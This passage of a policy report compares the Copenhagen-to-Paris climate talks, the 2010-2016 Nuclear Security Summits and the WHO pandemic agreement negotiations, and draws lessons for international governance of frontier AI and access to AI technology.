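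A few objectors could block adoption because the convention's members had never agreed on a voting rule, which resolution 45/212 had left open. On the first day in Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority, but that proposal did not get consensus either.

After more than seven hours, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord and attach it to the decision. Robert Orr, a UN official, told reporters that "take note" was shorthand for acceptance, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2009). That was a generous reading, since the official record, UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* (2010), states that there was no consensus to adopt the text and that several governments had formally objected.

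The compromise did let willing countries go ahead, since a government could add its name by writing to the secretariat. By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries, which together produced over 80% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had written to pledge action or join the Accord. The published version lists the EU and 113 countries, including China and India.

### From Cancún to the Paris Agreement

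In Cancún, Mexico, in December 2010, governments adopted much of what they had only noted a year earlier. They accepted the 2 °C aim and both finance promises, set up the Green Climate Fund and gave the Technology Mechanism its committee and centre. They also took official note of the national pledges. The Mexican hosts had consulted widely, and this time only Bolivia objected. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the decisions adopted. The rules were the same as in Copenhagen, but the chair had far more support for interpreting them flexibly.

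The Cancún decisions still contained no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed on that mandate in Durban, South Africa, in December 2011, when they set up a working group to develop "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". The group had to finish "as early as possible but no later than 2015". The result would fall under the climate convention, apply to all parties and take effect from 2020.

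The third option came from a late-night bargain. The EU would accept a second round of Kyoto targets only in return for a path to a treaty that covered every country. India resisted a firm commitment to a treaty, and ministers huddled on the conference floor until they found wording that both could accept. The phrase "legal force" was vague enough for India, while "applicable to all" ended the arrangement under which only rich countries negotiated targets. The mandate set a firm deadline but left the legal form loose, which was nearly the opposite of what the General Assembly had done in 1990.

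The group met its deadline. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it came into force in November 2016. It is a treaty, but many of its most important numbers are not legally binding.

| Subject | Copenhagen Accord | Paris Agreement | What binds in Paris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Below 2 °C | Well below 2 °C, with efforts to stay within 1.5 °C | A shared aim, with no national shares |
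| National pledges | One round, due in January 2010 | A new pledge every five years | Countries must submit pledges and pursue measures at home, but need not reach their targets |
| Reporting | International checks on rich countries; lighter consultation for most action by developing ones | One system, with expert review and flexibility for poorer countries | Countries must report |
| Finance | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Developed countries provide finance | The duty to provide it, without an amount |
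| Technology | A new mechanism | The same mechanism, with more cooperation | Cooperation, but no duty to hand over a particular technology |

A committee oversees compliance, but it may not punish anyone. The $100 billion is in a separate conference decision, outside the treaty.

The final draft of the 2015 Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, which made this a duty rather than a promise. On the last day, American officials insisted on "should", because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent, which Obama could not expect to get. The secretariat read the change out as a technical correction. The softer wording let Obama join without a Senate vote, but it also made it easier for his successor to leave. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

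### What became of the $100 billion

Developed countries reported that they had met the $30 billion promise for 2010 to 2012, though much of the money came from existing aid budgets. They met the larger target two years late. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that tracks the money at the donors' request, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022.

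Critics think even those figures are far too high. The OECD counts loans at their full value, although borrowers have to pay them back, and loans made up about 69% of the public money in 2022. Oxfam estimated that the real value of support in 2020 was between $21 billion and $24.5 billion, counting only the subsidy in each loan and discounting projects that were only partly about climate. In 2015, India's finance ministry found only $2.2 billion in disbursements from special climate funds credible, while the OECD had reported an average of $57 billion a year for 2013 and 2014.

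The leaders in Copenhagen made this dispute almost inevitable by allowing "public and private, bilateral and multilateral" money to count and leaving "mobilising" and "new and additional" undefined. The OECD and Oxfam also measure different things. A market-rate loan can pay for a solar farm, so it makes sense to include it in a total of money invested. But it costs the lender little or nothing, and developing countries understood the promise as help. If only help counts, donors were probably still well short in 2022. In Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again from a wide variety of sources.

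### Failure or foundation

Jeremy Hobbs of Oxfam called the Accord "a triumph of spin over substance", according to Associated Press' *Climate talks end with eye on next year* (2009). He had good reasons. The Accord's pledges were weaker in form than Kyoto's targets, and those first submitted were not enough to meet the 2 °C aim. The deleted deadline was for a treaty in 2010, but governments did not adopt one until 2015, and it applied only from 2020, so on this reading Copenhagen set the world back by most of a decade.

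But that assumes the 2010 treaty was achievable. Obama could not get a climate law through Congress, let alone a treaty through the Senate, and China had refused even a global emissions target that set no national shares. *The International Climate Change Regime*, from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, argues that the UN talks had more fundamental problems than bad chairing. A treaty in 2010 would probably have left out the two largest emitters, as Kyoto's targets had. The more certain harms from Copenhagen were a year of ill feeling and a finance promise too vague to enforce.

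The Accord can also be read as an early version of the Paris Agreement, and the similarities are too close to be a coincidence. Within weeks of the summit, Bodansky called the Accord a "potentially significant breakthrough" because China, India, Brazil and South Africa had agreed for the first time to list their climate pledges internationally and accept some outside scrutiny. He also thought it might be the high point of climate cooperation for some time, which proved too pessimistic.

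This second reading seems more accurate, although it can give the leaders too much credit. The Accord might have remained a list of pledges without the later conferences in Cancún and Durban. Negotiations under the Durban mandate also needed help from outside the UN. In November 2014, a year before Paris, Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' next climate targets, which removed much of the reason for other governments to wait.

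Paris also kept the Accord's main weakness, which is that countries choose their own targets. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century. Forecasts from around the time of Paris were well above 3 °C. But some of the drop is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, and nobody can say exactly how much.

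## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Four months after the Copenhagen conference, leaders and ministers from 47 countries met in Washington to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. They met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments made hundreds of specific promises and seem to have kept most of them, but they never tried to negotiate a treaty. These summits are probably the best evidence that leaders can reduce a danger without a negotiating mandate, although the promises did not cover most nuclear material and progress faded once the leaders stopped meeting.

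### A narrow subject

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, argues in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that terrorists could not make either material themselves, because that takes large and expensive plants. But a group that already had the material could build a crude bomb without too much difficulty, since enough design information is public. The best defence is therefore to keep terrorists from getting the material.

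A nuclear weapon requires only a small amount of material. The IAEA puts the threshold at about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*. It is published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that has ranked countries' nuclear security since 2012. More than 50 countries once had such material, partly because the Atoms for Peace programme had supplied research reactors that ran on HEU.

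The leaders called nuclear terrorism "one of the most challenging threats to international security" in the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010). They left disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons among states to other forums. This probably made it easier for India, Israel and Pakistan to take part, since they had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

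### Promises instead of a common text

Each summit produced a communiqué by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes the communiqués' recommendations as voluntary and full of caveats. In 2010 the leaders endorsed Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, but they did not define "vulnerable" or "secure", so no one could say in 2014 whether they had succeeded.

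The promises that countries made alongside the communiqué were more useful. A single country's promise, called a "house gift", might be to send its uranium back to the supplier or to pass a law against smuggling. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, called "gift baskets", on subjects where they wanted to go further than the communiqué. In 2016, 27 countries promised measures against insiders who might steal material, and 22 promised to minimise civilian use of HEU, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*. A government that disliked a joint promise could stay out of it, whereas in Copenhagen a few objectors had stopped the whole conference from adopting a text.

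Senior officials known as sherpas prepared each summit, and most governments submitted a progress report at the following one. An official who had neglected a promise therefore knew when the country's leader would have to face the other leaders. But the reports were hard to compare because governments had rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Materials* says the summits also used foreign leaders' desire for good relations with Obama to overcome old political obstacles, and gives Ukraine as its main example. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its HEU, removed more than half of it that year and sent away the rest in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Two years later Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, where bomb-grade uranium would have been a serious worry.

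### What countries gave up

Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last HEU between December 2010 and August 2017.

| Period | Summit participants | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the Seoul summit, March 2012 | Mexico, Ukraine | Serbia |
| Up to the Hague summit, March 2014 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Vietnam | Austria |
| Up to the last summit, April 2016 | Argentina, Switzerland | Jamaica, Uzbekistan |
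| After the last summit | Indonesia, Poland | Ghana |

Five of the 14 never took part in a summit, so the summits can't be the whole explanation. The United States had been helping countries remove material since the 1990s and expanded that work after the attacks of September 2001. But Mexico and Ukraine finished in the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina around the time of the last summit, which suggests the meetings served as deadlines.

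Argentina was able to give up its highly enriched uranium and still make medical isotopes because it had switched their production to low-enriched uranium. More than 40 kilograms of the highly enriched material left the country over several years. The United States could not take back about 4 kilograms more because of their form and composition, according to the White House's *Downblending in Argentina*. Argentina diluted these until they were no longer usable in a bomb.

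Some amounts elsewhere were much larger. Japan promised in The Hague to give up more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 to 22, a drop that supporters often cite, but most of it came before the summits could have had much effect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's first ranking, in January 2012, covered 32 countries, as Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012) reported. By January 2014 the number was 25, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014). A drop of ten countries in about six years is still impressive, because it leaves terrorist groups with fewer places to steal the material from.

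Counts of the promises made at the summits vary widely. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives over 260 national commitments at the first three summits, with more than three-quarters implemented, and nearly 90 more at the fourth. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935, probably because they include actions that governments reported but had not promised beforehand. Neither figure is fully independent, because the first comes from the host and the second relies mainly on governments' progress reports.

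An earlier count by the Arms Control Association and another non-profit found that countries had completed about 60% of their 2010 promises within a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That is a good result for summit promises, since the figure counts only completed promises, while the G7's scores also give half marks for work in progress.

### The treaty that was already waiting

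The summits' one important legal result came from a text that governments had negotiated years earlier. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered civil material in international transport. In 2005 its members adopted an amendment extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. Two-thirds of the members had to ratify the amendment for it to take effect, and most had not done so by the first summit.

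Leaders urged one another to ratify the amendment, and ratifications grew roughly fivefold between 2009 and 2016. Even the United States did not ratify until 2015. On 8 April 2016, a week after the final summit, Nicaragua's ratification brought the total to 102 of 152 members, enough for the amendment to take effect a month later, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*.

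By 2018, all but six of the 53 countries that took part in the summits had joined the amendment, compared with about two-thirds of the convention's other members. The summits probably made some difference, because most of the participants had left the amendment unratified for years, although they may have been keener on nuclear security to begin with. The leaders did not need a negotiating mandate because the amendment had already been negotiated. Leaders who meet on frontier AI have no comparable text on controlling the most capable models.

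The amendment is fairly weak. Kees Nederlof, who prepared Dutch positions for the summits, writes in the same volume that it excludes nearly all military material and has no verification. The original convention already required members to tell the IAEA about their laws, but only a small share had done so. Making the promises binding has therefore not made them much easier to check.

In The Hague in 2014, 35 countries tried to fill part of this gap by jointly promising to apply the IAEA's security guidance, which is otherwise voluntary. They also promised to assess themselves, invite peer reviews and ensure that the people in charge of security were competent. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016), the sponsors then turned the promise into an IAEA document, INFCIRC/869, that any member of the agency could join. China and India joined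 in 2016. Holgate considers it one of the summits' most powerful results because it leads governments to write the guidance into national regulations. But she adds that little happened afterwards, despite repeated diplomatic pressure.

### What the summits left out

The promises mainly covered civil material, although most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the total, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026). The countries that gave up all their HEU mostly had small stocks and little further use for them.

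Russia did not attend the 2016 summit. It objected to a selected group of countries trying to set the agenda for international organisations, and its relations with the United States had collapsed after it annexed Crimea. Countries that were not invited also resented being left out. The American organisers had kept the invitation list short because they thought a meeting of almost 200 leaders would achieve little.

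Many non-aligned countries worried that security measures would restrict the access to peaceful nuclear technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2016 the leaders answered that such measures "will not hamper the rights of States to develop and use nuclear energy", as quoted in Khovar's *Washington Nuclear Security Summit is last in that format* (2016). Holgate reports that some countries also hoped to use HEU in naval reactors, and that this caused a 2016 attempt to have whole regions formally recognised as HEU-free to fail.

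The summits never set a standard that every participant had to meet. A country could keep all its promises by organising training courses while guarding its nuclear material badly, and the count of promises would not show the poor security.

### After the leaders stopped meeting

In 2016 the leaders ended the series, which Holgate attributes to "summit fatigue". They approved five action plans for the organisations that would continue the work, among them the IAEA and Interpol. The plans were "to be carried out on a voluntary basis", according to the communiqué (White House, 2016). Senior officials would stay in touch through a new Contact Group.

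That December, ministers met at the IAEA, and the result disappointed most supporters of the summits. At the summits, countries had arrived with specific promises, but they did not continue this practice at the IAEA, although American diplomats had worked for months to preserve it. Holgate blames familiar disputes over funding, military material and disarmament, chiefly between countries that had been active in the summits. By 2018 she thought working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

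Progress had begun to slow before the last summit. Seven countries eliminated or greatly reduced their weapons-usable material in the two years before the 2014 index, but only Uzbekistan did so between then and the 2016 edition, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2016). The countries where this was easier had probably acted first. Improvement on other measures continued until 2018 and then slowed, as Physics Today's *Report warns against nuclear security complacency* (2020) describes. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*.

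The results in the 2026 edition, published in September, are worse. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, the American score fell from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest drop the index has recorded for any country, and Russia's fell by seven points to 47. Russia has also produced about 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023. Forty-seven countries still have not ratified the amended convention. However, the index identifies 12 countries that are still improving and helping others improve.

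These setbacks had other causes besides the end of the summits. The American drop came mainly from White House orders that weakened the independence of the country's nuclear regulator, and another summit is unlikely to have stopped a president from issuing them. The invasion of Ukraine damaged cooperation with Russia more than the end of the summits did. The United States and Russia had run an initiative against nuclear terrorism with 89 members, which paused after the invasion. Its successor has 63 members and does not include Russia, China or India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026).

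The index also has limits as evidence. It relies on public information, so it measures a country's rules better than how well guards follow them. The organisation that publishes it changes the criteria between editions, though it rescores earlier years to match. The organisation also advocates for nuclear security, and Holgate went to work there after the summits.

The pattern still suggests that results last when they don't need constant renewal. Uranium that has left a country rarely comes back, and the amendment remains in force. Cooperation, training and high-level attention do need renewal, and they declined when governments lost interest or fell out.

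### What could carry over to AI

The summits' most durable achievement, eliminating stocks of HEU, is the hardest to repeat with AI. When Argentina diluted its last HEU, the world's supply fell by 4 kilograms. But if a company deletes its copy of a dangerous AI model, any other copy is still dangerous, and an open-weight model may have thousands.

Protecting nuclear material is a better parallel. A model's parameters stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls until the developer publishes them or someone steals them. Governments could promise rules on screening staff, resisting cyberattacks and inviting outside experts to test security, much as they did for nuclear sites. Security would have to prevent even the first theft, though, because police, who have sometimes recovered stolen uranium, could never be sure they had found every copy of a stolen model.

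Dated promises and progress reports would be the easiest part to carry over to AI, because they require neither a treaty nor a physical asset. If the Paris Call's signatories meet again, they could add the missing reporting date. It would help to agree at the start on a common reporting form, which governments refused to do before Seoul. A small group could also make a promise and open it to others through an existing body, such as the network of AI safety institutes, as was done with INFCIRC/869.

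Getting promises from the right countries would be harder for a summit on frontier AI. Even a small stock of highly enriched uranium in a university reactor was dangerous, so dozens of governments had something useful to give up at the nuclear summits. An AI summit of 50 countries could collect plenty of promises without changing how the leading American and Chinese developers guard their models. The nuclear summits had the same weakness with American and Russian military stocks, but they could make progress elsewhere.

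Low-enriched uranium also made the promises easier to keep, because hospitals still got their isotopes and most researchers could go on using their reactors. An AI developer might similarly remove a model's detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens and still sell the model for nearly every other use. There is no such easy substitute when the dangerous skill is also the one customers want, as with finding flaws in software.

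## The pandemic agreement, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, 24 national leaders called for a treaty to prepare for the next one. By December, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up a body to negotiate it. The climate mandate took longer, coming 21 months after the Hague declaration. WHO members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no government can sign it yet because members still disagree about what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous viruses.

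### From a newspaper article to a mandate

European Council president Charles Michel, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus and 24 presidents and prime ministers called for "a new international treaty", rooted in WHO's constitution, in the article *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed* (2021). The 24 included Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron, Cyril Ramaphosa and Joko Widodo. The leaders wrote that another pandemic was a question of "not if, but when", that no government could deal with it alone, and that access to vaccines was still unequal.

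The leaders' proposal gave the idea a legal form, which the Call for Control of 2026 lacked, and placed it within an existing organisation, WHO. They set no deadline and could not give WHO orders, and the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and India did not sign. But supporters quickly took the idea to the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, and in May 2021 the Assembly agreed to hold a special session on it that November.

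The session opened five days after South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the virus, soon named Omicron. South African scientists had shared their genetic data promptly, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. This gave poorer countries a clear example of how little a country gains by sharing data, at a time when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose.

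The Assembly adopted the mandate, WHO's *The World Together* (2021), on 1 December. It set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body, open to all WHO members, to negotiate "a WHO convention, agreement or other international instrument". The body had to meet by 1 March 2022, discuss a working draft by 1 August, report on progress in 2023 and deliver its result in May 2024. WHO would provide the staff, and the members would work by consensus.

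The wording on legal form was a compromise. The EU, Britain and about 70 other countries had wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Brazil and India were reluctant to promise one. The negotiators agreed at their second meeting that the result should be legally binding, according to WHO's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Body* (2024).

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The central dispute follows from how companies develop vaccines:

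1. A laboratory in one country finds a new pathogen, and scientists work out its genetic sequence.
2. They share samples or the sequence with laboratories abroad, often through a public database.
3. Companies use these to design vaccines, tests and treatments.
4. The companies sell most of the first batches to governments that ordered early and paid well, which may not include the country that found the pathogen.

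In January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine without needing a sample of the virus. A government can withhold a sample until the recipient signs a contract, but anyone can download a sequence from an open database, much as anyone can download an open-weight AI model.

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Vaccine makers that receive flu viruses through the framework sign binding contracts to supply WHO with products or other help in a pandemic, even though the framework is not a treaty. Manufacturers also pay towards flu surveillance, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for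 the Americas.

Developing countries wanted a similar exchange for every pathogen that might cause a pandemic, covering sequences as well as samples. They asked for a guaranteed share of the products because donated vaccines had arrived late during COVID-19.

They also wanted the know-how to make their own, since a patent seldom contains enough detail to manufacture something reliably. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. But it would not help a WHO-backed centre in Cape Town copy its vaccine, so the scientists there had to work out the process themselves.

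Drug companies object most strongly to compulsory transfers of technology. Most experimental medicines fail, so companies rely on patents for the few successes to pay for the rest. They argue that investors will avoid pandemic research if governments can hand the results to competitors, and that a partner they choose is more likely to make a safe vaccine than one they are forced to teach. They also want pathogens' genetic sequences immediately, without negotiating for them, because delay leads to more deaths. They have been more flexible about products. In 2022 their main international federation, IFPMA, offered to reserve part of pandemic production for priority groups in poorer countries.

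The companies are right that speed matters, but signing a standard contract need not take long. Scientists shared more than 15 million coronavirus genomes through GISAID, a database that requires users to register and accept its terms.

The evidence on incentives is more mixed. During COVID-19, taxpayers carried much of the risk, and the US government helped pay for Moderna's trials and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. But private investors had funded the company for years before that, partly in the hope of profitable patents. The negotiators recognised in the agreement's preamble that intellectual property protection "is important for the development of new medicines" and that there are concerns about its effect on prices.

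### A missed deadline and a softer text

The negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline. The draft that WHO published that month has agreed passages highlighted in green, those close to agreement in yellow, and the rest unhighlighted. Even the green passages were provisional, because the negotiators worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The Assembly gave them up to another year.

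At the same meeting, the Assembly did adopt amendments to the International Health Regulations, a treaty on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". Such amendments bind every member that does not object in time, and these took effect for most members in September 2025. The United States rejected them. As with the nuclear security amendment, governments found it easier to strengthen a treaty they already had than to agree on a new one.

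Negotiators held 13 formal rounds of talks on the new agreement and had to extend nine of them, according to Science Africa. In April 2025 they agreed that manufacturers would set aside a share of their production, which was one of the developing countries' main requests. After a session of more than 24 hours, only technology transfer was still in dispute. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted firmer obligations, as Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes. The negotiators agreed on a text on 16 April.

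The countries that wanted voluntary transfer got most of what they asked for. The WHO adopted the agreement the following month (WHO, 2025). Under Article 11, governments must promote technology transfer "as mutually agreed", the phrase negotiators had used for forests in 1992. A footnote defines this as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse. Governments will also "encourage" patent holders to waive royalties or keep them reasonable during a pandemic, particularly for manufacturers in developing countries.

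Governments keep their right under world trade rules to license a patent without its owner's consent. That would not have helped the scientists in Cape Town much, because such a licence does not oblige the owner to teach anyone the process. A more promising provision requires each country to have a policy on conditions in its research grants that promote fair access, which may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A government that pays for vaccine research can therefore demand sharing before the company has anything to protect.

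The terms for sharing production are more definite. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to health risk and need.

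These duties would come from contracts between WHO and the companies. But the negotiators left the definition of "participating manufacturer" to a later annex, so nobody yet knows which companies, if any, would have to take part.

Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed the agreement, insisted on a vote. On 19 May 2025, 124 countries voted in favour in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Italy, Poland and Russia were among those that abstained. The full Assembly adopted the agreement the next day. Unlike the objectors in Copenhagen, Slovakia could not block the agreement, because the Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority.

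### The unfinished annex

The negotiators could agree in 2025 partly because they postponed the details of the exchange. Article 12 sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) and puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". It leaves the definitions, contracts and day-to-day operation to an annex. In the resolution adopting the agreement, WHO (2025) gave a new working group a year to negotiate that annex.

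| | Mandate of December 2021 | Mandate of May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | An agreement on pandemics | The annex, then preparations for putting the agreement into practice |
| Legal form | Open at first; binding by the negotiators' own decision | An annex to a treaty |
| First deadline | May 2024, missed | May 2026, missed |
| Extended deadline | May 2025, met by leaving out the annex | May 2027 |

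The hardest question is when a company should become bound to share. Developing countries want it to sign a contract before it gets a sample or sequence. The African Group told the 2026 Assembly that "delaying contracts until products are produced" and patented was "procrastination", according to *WHA79*, by Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. Asking for the contract first makes sense as bargaining, because a company that already has its vaccine has little reason to sign. Namibia's delegate warned against writing "shall" for countries that provide pathogens and "options" for companies that owe benefits.

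Developed countries want to let people use sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Some governments have proposed a hybrid system, with one open route to the data and another that requires a contract. Pakistan's delegate said this would protect "the commercial privileges of a handful of manufacturers". Critics quoted in South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, add that without registration nobody could tell who had used a sequence or what they owed.

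A company would probably not choose the contract if it could get the same data without one. But a closed system may not prevent this, because a virus that spreads will soon reach countries that publish sequences openly, and a company could use theirs. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's answer that "availability somewhere" is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Pakistan's point is fair for the first days of an outbreak, when only one country may have the sequence, but weaker a month later.

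The African Group has proposed what it calls a federated model. Countries or regions would keep their own samples and data, and a manufacturer would need an access agreement with them as well as a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would give more control to the countries where outbreaks start, but it could also slow research in an emergency if one country's office were overwhelmed or its government wanted better terms.

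In November 2025 the draft annex was still full of bracketed text, which marks wording not yet agreed. Developing countries offered standard contracts to speed up the talks, according to Third World Network, but the group still missed its deadline. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the negotiations for up to a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The group must submit the annex to the Assembly of May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if it finishes early. Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish in 2026, while many other countries warned against rushing.

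Progress since then has been slow. At the September meeting, governments still had not agreed on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. The definition determines which samples and sequences the contracts will cover. That autumn, heads of state and government called in a UN declaration for negotiators to conclude the talks, but did not settle any of the disputed points.

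The latest round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 with what negotiators called significant progress on access and benefits, but they did not finish the annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions, in January, February and March 2027, which leaves little chance of a special Assembly session in 2026. Governments are still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

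The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to MyJoyOnline. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification goes at a similar pace, the pandemic agreement would enter into force in early 2029. If a pandemic starts before then, any government that follows the agreement will be doing so voluntarily, as the Assembly has urged.

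### The American withdrawal

Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the other members finished the agreement without American negotiators, according to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net. The US government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News.

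This is a serious gap, since Moderna and Pfizer are both American. Their products could still be included, because the contracts would be between WHO and individual companies, and an American company could probably sign one whatever its government thought of the agreement. But the company would need a reason to sign, and it can get what it needs without promising WHO anything if new sequences go straight to GenBank. The US government runs GenBank, one of the main public databases of genetic sequences, and anyone can use it without registering.

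The withdrawal also removed a government that had often defended the drug industry's position. That has not obviously made the talks easier, because European countries with large drug companies are still negotiating.

### Why one annex can hold up the treaty

The pandemic agreement cannot enter into force until governments agree on its annex, whereas a framework convention can do so while they are still negotiating the details. The missing annex therefore also holds up the agreement's finished provisions on surveillance, health workers and supply chains.

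The arrangement gives developing countries leverage over rich ones, because rich countries cannot have the rest of the agreement until they settle the terms of the exchange. African governments lacked this leverage on desertification.

In 2021 the leaders wrote in general terms about improving the production and distribution of vaccines. Under the mandate, governments have since gone further and agreed on a figure of 20% and on the principle of binding contracts. They probably would not have got that far without a body that had to keep meeting. The mandate moved the dispute over access into the negotiation, but companies still control the know-how, and countries where outbreaks begin still control the first samples. There is also no penalty for missing the May 2027 deadline, and the Assembly can extend the talks again, as it did in 2024 and 2026.

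## How disputes over access to technology affect binding commitments

In the pandemic talks, developing countries can hold back virus samples until they know what they will get in return. Most governments have nothing like that to offer or withhold in AI. They can refuse to sign an agreement and, if their markets are large enough, refuse to buy the technology.

### Who has frontier AI and what others want

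The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tabassi and colleagues cite. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). That number is hard to check, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, they would still have fewer GPUs than one large American data centre.

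Most countries therefore rely on models from elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice as between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Access to open-weight models is harder to cut off, but running them can require a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

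Governments without this technology want different things. Tabassi and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. António Guterres asked for "locked-in" access for developing countries. Richer American allies mainly want assurance that they can keep using the best American models. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants a say for countries that are already adding AI to public services but have no influence over how companies build or release it.

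Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good, and asks who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology". That is a sensible question about a chatbot in a clinic, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that sees its competitors using AI.

### Safety as a reason to withhold technology

Renata Dwan, who was on the UN team for the 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that the subject of AI safety met a good deal of resistance in those talks. Some developing countries asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" There was also some suspicion that safety rules would become another unequal bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

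Dwan's account is one participant's recollection, but it fits the priorities governments stated in 2026. She also thinks there is now more agreement that safety and risk management need discussion.

The usual argument for restricting access to a dangerous capability is that keeping it out of circulation protects everyone. A model that finds flaws in software could help a criminal attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago, and the hospital in Nairobi would probably have less help. A country can therefore be safer without a technology if attackers do not have it either.

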